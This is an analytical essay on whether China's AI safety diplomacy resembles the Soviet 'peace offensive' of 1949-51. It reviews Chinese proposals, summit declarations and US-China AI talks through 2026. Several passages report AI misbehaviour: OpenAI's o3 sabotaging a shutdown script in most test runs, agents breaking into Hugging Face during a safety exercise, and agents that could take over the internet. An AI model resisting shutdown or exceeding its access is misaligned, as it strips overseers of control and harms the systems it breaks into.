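# Is China's AI safety diplomacy a new "peace offensive"? The suspicions on both sides and the Cold War record

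## What was a Cold War peace offensive, and why is China's AI diplomacy compared to one?

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and for keeping the most advanced chips out of China's hands. Editors at China's state-run Global Times replied that the talk of safety concealed a plan to contain China, and called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Some American analysts make a similar accusation against China, saying that it warns of AI's dangers and signs international declarations about them in order to slow the United States.

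In the Cold War, a "peace offensive" was a state's public campaign for peace or disarmament that its rival suspected of serving to weaken or divide it. The term was used by the suspicious side. The organisers of the best-known Soviet campaign called themselves partisans of peace, while their American critics put the word "peace" in quotation marks. China's AI safety diplomacy (its proposals, signatures and talks about the dangers of AI, as distinct from its domestic rules) looks similar. A state that the American president describes as behind in a powerful technology is warning the world about that technology and asking for common rules. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on what the Soviet campaign was and what Americans at the time got right about it.

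### The Soviet campaign of 1949 to 1951

The campaign opened with a world peace congress in Paris and Prague in the spring of 1949. On 19 March 1950 the congress's permanent committee, meeting in Stockholm, adopted the Stockholm Appeal, the text that made the movement famous. The appeal, reprinted with Webb (1950), a State Department telegram, is three sentences long. Its signers demand an unconditional ban on the atomic weapon, enforced by strict international control, promise to regard any government that uses the weapon first as a war criminal, and call on people of good will everywhere to sign. The text does not mention capitalism or socialism. On 20 June the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, endorsed the petition, which made the state's support public.

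The World Peace Council, remembered as the campaign's sponsor, came slightly later. The organisers had planned a second congress for Sheffield in November 1950. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, denounced it in advance as a "bogus forum of peace", and his government turned away so many foreign delegates that the organisers moved it to Warsaw. There the delegates authorised the Council, which the French physicist and Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie later led. They also gave a standing tribute to the delegate from North Korea, whose army had invaded the South in June. The audience booed the American lawyer O. John Rogge, until then a regular of the movement, when he accused the Communists of violence in Korea and Tibet and repudiated the Stockholm Appeal.

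Joliot-Curie claimed 273,470,566 signatures, or one human being in eight. His country-by-country figures survive in the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive* (1951). They list 115 million signatures from the Soviet Union and 17 million from East Germany, which had a population of 18.5 million, so the signers there must have included many infants. One American Communist newspaper printed a photograph of triplet toddlers who had given their fingerprints. The committee, which investigated Communist influence in American life, estimated that 86 per cent of the signatures came from countries under Communist rule, where refusing to sign meant defying the government. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world* gives a different total of about 500 million, which it credits to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and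 the size of the gap suggests that neither total is reliable.

Still, 14 per cent of Joliot-Curie's total, some 38 million signatures, came from countries where people were free to refuse. He claimed over 14 million in Italy and 12 million in France, against 1.35 million in the United States. Even if the true numbers were much lower, a great many people wanted the bomb outlawed and signed without being forced.

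China also took part. The People's Republic, founded only the year before, ran its own signature drive from May to November 1950, and Joliot-Curie's table lists 44 million signatures from it. *Bellicose peace*, a history of that drive, counts it among the new state's first mass campaigns. It also discusses how the World Peace Council praised China as a "fortress for the protection of world peace" in 1954, just after the country had fought in Korea. The Council praised China because of the war, since the movement's leaders saw fighting on the right side as a service to peace.

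The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in atomic weapons. It had tested its first bomb only the year before the committee met in Stockholm, and American instruments detected another test in the autumn of 1951. The United States had far more bombs and a far stronger strategic air force to deliver them, and Soviet leaders knew this from their own intelligence services.

### How Washington read it

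Speaking at Harvard on 22 June 1950, just before the Korean War began, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson called the Soviet peace campaign a Trojan dove, according to the press report *Soviet "Peace" Talk Is "Trojan Dove"*. He said that efforts to settle differences with Moscow would be useless until Soviet leaders accepted a philosophy of live and let live. The congressional committee went further in April 1951, calling the campaign the most dangerous hoax that international Communism had ever devised and criticizing the Stockholm Appeal clause by clause.

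A ban on atomic weapons, they argued, would deprive the United States of the weapon in which it led, while the Soviet Union kept its own bombs in secret. The demand for strict international control was hollow, they said, because control required inspectors inside each country's plants, and Moscow had already rejected an American plan that provided for them. The clause about war criminals condemned whoever used an atomic weapon first, regardless of who started the war, so it would restrain the United States from using atomic weapons against a Soviet-backed invasion by ordinary troops. The committee also thought that the campaign was aimed at the people who made and transported weapons. It cited a call for "the refusal of scientific workers to work for the production of death", and observed that the organisers meant this for capitalist countries only.

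Much of this holds without any theory of Communism. Any state that is behind in a weapon has reason to want it banned, and any state with large armies has reason to want wars decided by armies alone. President Truman said in September 1950 that Soviet forces were far larger than defence required. On both counts, the Stockholm Appeal appears to have suited Soviet military interests.

Other parts of the committee's case are weaker. Its members thought the appeal was obviously a smoke screen for the attack on South Korea three months later, but the peace campaign was by then a year old, so the timing proves little. Worse, they borrowed a rule from Willi Münzenberg, a former Communist propagandist, who had written that the louder Hitler talked of peace, the surer one could be that he was planning an attack. Münzenberg was right about Hitler, but the rule is useless in general, because a government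 that follows it will take even a generous proposal as a sign of attack and can never learn anything from what its rival offers.

The State Department had a more practical worry, that the United Nations General Assembly might endorse a version of the appeal. In September 1950 Webb, then acting Secretary of State, expected the Soviet delegation to introduce a milder and more attractive text there. He feared that other delegations would find it hard to reject outright and would look for an acceptable amendment. He thought American diplomats could either expose the appeal and vote it down or sponsor a counter-proposal, but his staff had tried to draft one without producing anything suitable. A peace offensive can embarrass a rival government even if the proposal never becomes a treaty, because the rival has to refuse it in public.

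### What Stalin wrote in private

In 1951 Americans had to infer Soviet motives from Soviet conduct. Historians have since read some of Stalin's papers, which partly support the Americans' suspicion but also complicate it. Yegorova (2003), in *The evolution of Stalin's postwar perception of external threat*, used his personal archive, much of which remains closed, and found that his alarm rose and fell. In September 1946 a senior colleague, Andrei Zhdanov, reported that Stalin ruled out a new war in the near future and regarded Western threats as blackmail. By January 1951 Stalin was telling the leaders of Eastern Europe to have their armies formed and equipped by the end of 1953, when he expected NATO to have completed its reorganisation. In 1952 he told Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that all the Americans' strength lay in air raids and the atom bomb.

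Stalin also understood the uses of a peace campaign. On 17 February 1951, four days before the World Peace Council met in Berlin, he gave the party newspaper Pravda an interview about the Soviet Union's peaceful policy (*German History in Documents and Images*). Asked whether a new world war was unavoidable, he said it was not, at least for the present, and that the outcome depended on how firmly the forces of peace resisted the warmongers. Dobrenko (2016) concludes in *Conspiracy of peace* that the motives for the Soviet peace campaign lay chiefly in international politics and only secondarily in domestic politics.

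The most telling documents are two letters Stalin wrote on 17 December 1951. Egypt had proposed a resolution at that session of the UN General Assembly to ban atomic weapons unconditionally. Stalin, who was on holiday, complained to Georgy Malenkov, one of his closest deputies, that the Soviet delegation's instructions left it out. He wrote that passing that one resolution would be "our major victory" and that the delegates could make concessions on everything else, including cuts in conventional arms, which were "not important". Later that day he wrote again to insist that the ban cover production as well as testing.

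That second letter suggests he wanted more than applause. Yegorova admits that his real motives are hard to establish, but her best guess is that American superiority in bombs and bombers worried him and that he would have welcomed anything that hindered the production of more. If she is right, he made the proposal out of real fear, to hold the Americans back.

Even the House Committee on Un-American Activities said that the Communists "fear our superiority in the field of atomic weapons". The committee included this statement in a list of Communist deceptions, and its members did not see it as a concession.

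### Three questions in one

That sentence shows how easily people confuse several questions. Whether a peace proposal is "genuine" can be a question about sincerity (whether the state fears what it says it fears), intent (whether it made the proposal to slow its rival), or advantage (whether the agreement would favour it, whatever its leaders felt or planned). People who argue about a rival's good faith tend to settle whichever question is easiest and then treat the other two as settled.

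A schoolteacher in Milan might have signed the Stockholm Appeal in 1950 because she dreaded another war, with no thought of slowing the Americans. Stalin backed the same appeal, and although he was probably sincere too, he very likely did mean to slow them. Whatever its supporters intended, the ban on atomic weapons it called for would have deprived the United States of its chief military advantage over the Soviet Union, because the ban's effect depended only on its terms and the two countries' arsenals.

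For a government deciding whether to negotiate, advantage deserves the closest attention. It depends largely on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other complies. An unenforced ban in 1951 would have bound whichever side had a free press and an inquisitive legislature. A ban with inspectors might have left both countries safer, even though one of them would have lost its lead. Intent matters mostly as a clue to whether the other side would cheat. Sincerity matters because a frightened rival may accept terms that a merely cunning one would refuse.

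Stalin feared the American bomb. The appeal warned of the mass annihilation of people, a danger to everybody, which was not the Soviet leadership's doctrine. When Malenkov said in March 1954 that a new world war would mean the ruin of civilisation, his colleagues treated this as a theoretical error, because they held that capitalism would perish in such a war and socialism would win. So a state may campaign about a common danger while its leaders fear something narrower, the rival who holds the weapon.

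### Carrying the comparison over to AI

The distinction matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. Much of the present argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One feared danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Amodei's essay gave the example of a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own) that might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Unlike an American bomb, which threatened Soviet cities, a system that nobody can stop also threatens the country that built it. A Chinese official could therefore fear such a system equally in a Californian laboratory and in one in Hangzhou. But an official who feared only the Californian one, as Stalin would have, could describe his fear in the same words.

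The balance of power is also less lopsided now. President Trump says the United States leads in AI, but The Korea Times noted that Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable. The American reading of 1951, that the Soviets wanted a ban because they were losing, was persuasive because no one disputed the gap. That explanation is weaker when the gap is small or hard to measure.

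The wish to slow a rival also exists on both sides. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China through export controls, and Amodei wants to keep those controls so that America stays ahead. Chinese developers can follow closely behind through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In early September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese firms of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of leading models. If the accusation is sound, a pause by the leading American companies would give Chinese developers time to catch up, but it would also leave them with no newer models to copy. This makes it harder to work out who would gain from a pause than who would have gained from a ban on the atomic bomb in 1950.

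## What has China proposed and signed on AI safety since 2023?

None of the main international texts on AI that China has proposed or signed since 2023 calls for an outright ban, as the Stockholm Appeal did. None asks a government or company to stop or pause developing AI models, and none provides for inspections. Critics can still accuse China of warning about AI's dangers to hold back a rival's AI development (the "slowdown charge"), because warnings can influence voters, regulators and engineers without a treaty. But they have to explain how such mild texts would slow a rival down.

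### The two halves of the 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) published the text two days later as *Global AI Governance Initiative*, and on 23 October China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The text has a short preamble and eleven paragraphs introduced by the words "we would like to suggest the following", none of which contains a promise that another government could hold China to.

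Critics and defenders of China quote different parts of the text. The defenders' favourite paragraph could have been written by the British or American government. China proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier systems. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, build them so that others can review, monitor and trace them, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Elsewhere, China asks countries to work together against terrorists who would misuse AI, and asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI.

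The paragraph before the one on testing says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep others from developing it, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but Washington had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi spoke. Critics quote this paragraph as proof that China is using the talk of safety to complain about chip restrictions.

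They are right that the complaint is there and that it serves China. But it does little to support the charge that China wants to slow American AI. Lifting export controls would speed up Chinese AI without slowing American laboratories. In the same paragraph, Beijing calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technologies under open-source terms, which would spread the technology faster.

The part of the Initiative most likely to slow developers is the one on testing, because a company that must pass a test before releasing a model will release it later. But the text doesn't specify who would run the tests, what level of danger would delay a release, or any penalty. Another paragraph calls for a gradual approach, decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so each government would decide for itself how much testing to require.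 A country that tested strictly could lose ground to one that did not, and the Initiative includes no way to verify how strictly each country tests.

In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a column written shortly after the announcement, Huang says he thinks the Initiative's language on risk is close enough to British and American proposals to make cooperation possible. He thinks Beijing was also using the Initiative to fight the chip controls and court developing countries. Beijing wanted any international AI institution to sit within the United Nations, where developing countries have more say than they do in the G7. Huang found it striking that the announcement came two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit.

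Huang also shows that China was complaining about access before the Initiative. A Chinese position paper on AI ethics from November 2022 denounced the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", and in July 2023 China's UN ambassador accused an unnamed developed country of building exclusive clubs to maintain its technological hegemony. Beijing seems to have applied an old complaint to a new subject. That is ordinary diplomacy, and a government can do it whether or not it believes AI is dangerous.

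Huang's hardest example for China's defenders to explain is from 2021, when China joined a UNESCO text that called for an end to mass surveillance. By Huang's account, China would have had to ban some of its own uses of AI to honour that pledge, so Beijing evidently does not treat everything it signs as a constraint. Huang also notes, less importantly, that the official English version of the Initiative uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements used "safety". Both words translate the Chinese *ānquán*. Huang reads the change as a possible sign of more practical concerns, but it may just be a translator's choice.

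### Bletchley

China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, went to the British summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that both China and the United States signed the joint declaration published that day.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, as reprinted by a blogger, is most specific about frontier AI. It says that companies developing unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluation. The signatories encourage these companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and "issues of control". Beijing and Washington therefore both signed a statement about losing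 control of AI. It binds neither government, and a company could follow it fully without delaying a model.

The next day a smaller group backed a statement on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It does not list China or any Chinese company. China's absence is weak evidence of its motives, because the list does not show whether Beijing refused or the British never asked.

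### Geneva and Seoul, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Their counterpart was Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, who was joined by colleagues from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

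The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and complained about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. American officials had said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. The two sides produced no joint text and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

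The Geneva meeting provides almost no evidence of what China wanted. Chinese diplomats would have raised export controls there whether they cared only about chips or also feared runaway AI.

A week later Seoul hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement that was more concrete than Bletchley's. They agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and they listed a model's ability to evade human oversight among the dangers. China did not sign. If Beijing wanted texts it could use to slow American laboratories, this one was better than most, although signing it would also have invited questions about thresholds in China.

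One Chinese company went further than its government. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models, joined fifteen other firms in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge announced at the same summit. The firms promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Of the commitments made at summits in these years, this came closest to a promise to stop building dangerous models, but it was made by companies, most of them outside China.

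### Pledges about weapons

Military AI has its own series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). China and the United States both endorsed the general call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States and about sixty other governments endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

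In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the later Shenzhen meeting. Beijing was accepting an American request. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a US arms control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

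It is hard to say how much China gave up with this pledge. No outsider can inspect its nuclear command system to check that it is keeping the pledge, and if its generals never meant to let a computer launch a missile, China gave up nothing. The pledge would not slow AI development in either country, since it restricts only one use of AI.

### Paris, Shanghai and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The statement dealt more with access, jobs and energy than with catastrophic risks, so it was easy for Beijing to sign, and the American refusal let China look like the more cooperative power without having to give anything up.

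That July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing wanted to base in Shanghai. The White House had published its own AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", three days earlier. Some of the Chinese plan's thirteen points are about risk assessment and safety standards, but much of the plan, if carried out, would expand and speed up the use of AI by spreading it through industry, building data centres and networks, sharing open-source software and helping poorer countries catch up.

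The proposed organisation could matter more than the plan, because an institution can outlast the speech that announces it. Li said it would promote cooperation, and he did not present it as a regulator with power over anyone's laboratories. If it grew, it would give Beijing a say in standards and a following among developing countries. American officials have reason to dislike that influence, whether or not the organisation delays any AI models.

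China and the United States both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Its terms are voluntary, and it too devotes a lot of space to access to AI. Across these meetings, China has been more willing to sign broad texts about development than detailed ones about severe risk. This fits a government that wants technology and standing better than one trying to frighten the world into halting AI development.

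### The three summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments started a regular dialogue on AI only in September, during trade negotiations in New York. China's Commerce Ministry said Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first AI dialogue under the trade talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by 央视新闻, the state broadcaster CCTV's news service. Both men outrank the officials who had met in Geneva. They also negotiate tariffs, so either side could offer a promise on AI in exchange for something unrelated.

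The Washington summit followed within days. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two governments' accounts, which match almost word for word. The governments agreed to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House account uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese account uses "AI". Neither account mentions a limit on AI development.

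Trump explicitly ruled out a slowdown. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as adding, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". If "they" meant the Chinese, he was accusing China of wanting to slow the United States down, after saying that it shared his position. He may equally have meant his critics at home.

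The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but it is still largely undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

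VOA's leading example was an American incident in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If more incidents of that kind happen in American laboratories, Washington would send Beijing most of the early warnings. Chinese officials could learn a good deal from them about what the newest American systems can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

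There are signs that Beijing wanted the arrangement to be at least partly enforceable. Before the November round, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which set out what the two sides might settle, citing people involved in the negotiations. The account said they should define which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what follows if it does not. It warned against leaving all this as an oral understanding. The post commits nobody, but the reporting duty it describes is the first obligation in this history that a government could be caught breaking. That duty would slow development only if reporting an incident led someone to halt the work that had caused it.

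In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The day after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the Chinese account in the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for joint work against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, repeating the language of the 2023 Initiative. Centrum.cz found no mention of limits on military systems in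 the Chinese foreign ministry's version. It also asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

The only public evidence for the military pledge is the word of an American official. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

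The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The last column of the table judges each text as written, leaving aside what it might do to public opinion.

| Date | Text or meeting | Binding force | Would it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023, Sept 2024, Feb 2026 | REAIM military summits: China endorsed only the first text, the US the first two | None | No; they concern military use |
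| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative (China's proposal) | None; suggestions | Only if states made its testing clause law; its access clauses would speed China up |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: China and the US | Political declaration | No |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | No joint text | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement: the US, not China | Political declaration | Possibly, if states set and enforced thresholds |
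| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi sentence on nuclear weapons | Leaders' word, no verification | No |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement: China, not the US | Political declaration | No |
| July 2025 | Action Plan and proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | None; proposals | No; the plan promotes wider use |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration: China and the US | Voluntary | No |
| Sept 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in both governments' statements, no published rules | Only if a reported incident led to a halt |
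| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Oral, by the American account | No; it might limit some autonomous weapons |

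## What is the argument that China wants to slow American AI?

Even a mild text could slow one side down if that side obeyed it and the other ignored it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, build the fullest version of the slowdown charge on this possibility. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write that China has "a strong preference for international arms control on AI technologies", and their reasons come down to five premises:

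1. China trails the United States in the most capable models and in the hardware that runs them.
2. A country that is behind gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.
3. American law would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it.
4. Nobody could catch the cheating, because a model that drafts legal briefs can also write phishing emails, and an inspector would find nothing to count.
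5. Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War signed arms agreements and broke them.

People who make this argument conclude that Beijing talks about AI rules to gain an advantage. They want Washington to refuse agreements on such rules, keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, and develop AI as fast as it can.

The premises are all about who would gain from an agreement and who would break it. If they are true, they show that China has a motive to slow the United States, but not that it is trying to. Dodge and Hochberg don't consider whether Chinese leaders might also be afraid of AI. Yet they describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model, in 79 of 100 runs, sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, and they write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". If two advocates of racing ahead find this alarming, a Chinese official could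 too.

### The part that Claude wrote

In a note at the end, Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, and that the section's ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of them. Many of the section's dates and figures are right, but some of its claims are wrong.

They say that R1, the model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that shook the stock market in January 2025, reportedly cost under $6 million to train. DeepSeek had published that figure for an earlier model, V3, and it covered only the final training run, so it understates what Chinese progress cost. They also say that independent estimates put the half-life of America's hold on chips and chipmaking at five to ten years. One of the four works they cite for this is a RAND report on a different subject, protecting AI models from theft.

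Dodge and Hochberg's worst error is their claim that the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 both treated AI as a class of weapons that governments could count and cap. The American plan was about winning a race, and the Chinese one mostly promoted wider use of AI. That plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization, announced with it, are the only Chinese proposals they cite as evidence of Beijing's interest in arms control.

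### How far behind is China?

China does trail the United States in AI. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Council also cited estimates of a seven-month American lead and thought it might be widening, because American firms now use AI to speed up work on their next models. In August the German broadcaster DW described China as a few months behind, down from as much as five years.

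DeepSeek had a reason to make the gap look small, and CAISI, an American agency, may have had a reason to make it look large, so their fairly close figures are somewhat more credible. CAISI compared only publicly released models. If American laboratories are holding back stronger ones, their real lead is longer.

A lag of eight months is short by Cold War standards. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. A laboratory only eight months behind can reasonably hope to catch up on its own, so it needs a pause less than Stalin needed a ban on the bomb. If the gap is widening, though, catching up is less likely and a pause looks more attractive.

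### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Whether China would gain from a slowdown depends on its terms. If both countries slowed by the same proportion and kept their word, the United States would stay ahead and China would have given up its best chance of catching up. China would do much better under a cap on capability at the level of today's best models, because its companies could reach that level without breaking any rule. It would do better still if American developers stopped and Chinese developers did not. If Chinese developers were eight months behind, they would reach the Americans' stopping point in eight months at their present pace, or in sixteen at half that pace.

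How fast Chinese developers advanced during an American halt would depend on how much they rely on distillation. Dodge and Hochberg think they rely on it heavily. They write, without giving a source, that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models. They also write that China releases its open models in a way that damages the business of the leading American companies. If Chinese developers do rely heavily on distillation, a halt would help them only until they matched the last American models. To go further, they would need research of their own.

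An agreement might also restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. According to DW, Chinese companies turned to open models after American restrictions cut them off from the best chips. A rule against such models would probably hurt those companies more than it would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument about chips is stronger. If America's hold on chipmaking will fade within a decade, then every month its laboratories pause uses up some of that advantage while China builds its own chip industry. This would be true even if Beijing kept all its promises and its leaders were terrified of AI.

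### Who would keep an agreement?

The imbalance that Dodge and Hochberg describe is plausible for a binding treaty. An American company that cheated would have to worry about courts, a free press and employees who talk to reporters, while a Chinese company that cheated with the Party's approval would have much less to fear. The Soviet Union did break arms agreements. Dodge and Hochberg don't mention it, but China's signature on the UNESCO text against mass surveillance also supports their argument.

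But the AI declarations China has signed are not binding treaties, and no American court could enforce the Bletchley Declaration against OpenAI. The premise about cheating applies to a binding treaty, which Beijing has not proposed.

Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism about inspections is also in tension with the policy they recommend. They say that computing power, trained models and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they ask for strict controls on all of these, including chips already in circulation. They could fairly reply that Washington can refuse to sell a chip without asking Beijing, whereas an inspector needs Beijing's permission to enter a Chinese data centre. But then the obstacle to verification is the need for China's consent as well as the nature of AI, and negotiators can bargain for that consent. Export controls also have gaps. Dodge and Hochberg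 themselves cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

### Has China asked for a slowdown?

Dodge and Hochberg do not quote any Chinese official or document asking for a slowdown, and none of the main texts since 2023 contains such a request. The closest thing to a plan to gain time is a report on relations with the United States rather than AI policy. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research arm of China's Ministry of State Security, published it in May 2026, on the day Trump landed in Beijing. Garcia (2026) points out in *Lost in Translation* that the report's central term, "strategic stalemate", is Mao Zedong's name for the middle phase of a long war, when the weaker side uses a lull to build up its strength.

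Garcia thinks the report reflects how officials in Beijing see the rivalry, but also that their wish for stability is probably genuine. The report covers US-China relations as a whole and does not discuss AI safety. A government can also want a quiet few years to grow stronger without expecting its rival to stop advancing.

In September 2026 Beijing had an unusually good opportunity to encourage an American slowdown, because Amodei had just called for one. Instead the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reported, and the Global Times attacked him. This is only weak evidence against the slowdown charge, because Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China, and Chinese officials could hardly have praised one part of his essay while ignoring the other.

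Much of the pressure on American laboratories to slow down has come from other Americans. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, is a reply to some of them. Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development, and he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were promoting a bill to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States. The month before, thousands of AI company employees had signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

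### Milder accusations

Many people who distrust China's AI diplomacy accuse Beijing of something less than trying to slow America down, such as wanting to write the rules. Dodge and Hochberg make both accusations. They believe Beijing would use the World AI Cooperation Organization to spread technology to China and its allies while imposing "regulatory delay on the leader". The first part is plausible, since Premier Li Qiang openly presented sharing technology as a goal. It is harder to see how the organisation would delay the United States, since Washington need not join it or follow its rules. If enough other countries adopted those rules and shut out American models that broke them, American companies would lose sales, but they could still develop new models as fast as before.

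Another accusation is that China wants relief from export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the Chinese side sought this in Geneva in 2024. By his account, China sent foreign policy experts to meet American technical experts. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urges Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which the US would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He still favours talks on how to test models for extreme risks, partly because Chinese researchers now take those risks more seriously. If he is right about Geneva, Beijing wanted to use those talks to speed up its own AI.

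The Free Beacon argues more generally that no AI treaty would hold. It says that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop four more countries from getting the bomb, and that American promises of protection did more than the treaty to prevent others from building one. It calls a one-sided American pause "unilateral disarmament". It does not claim that China is seeking a pause, and its objection would apply equally to a treaty that China proposed sincerely.

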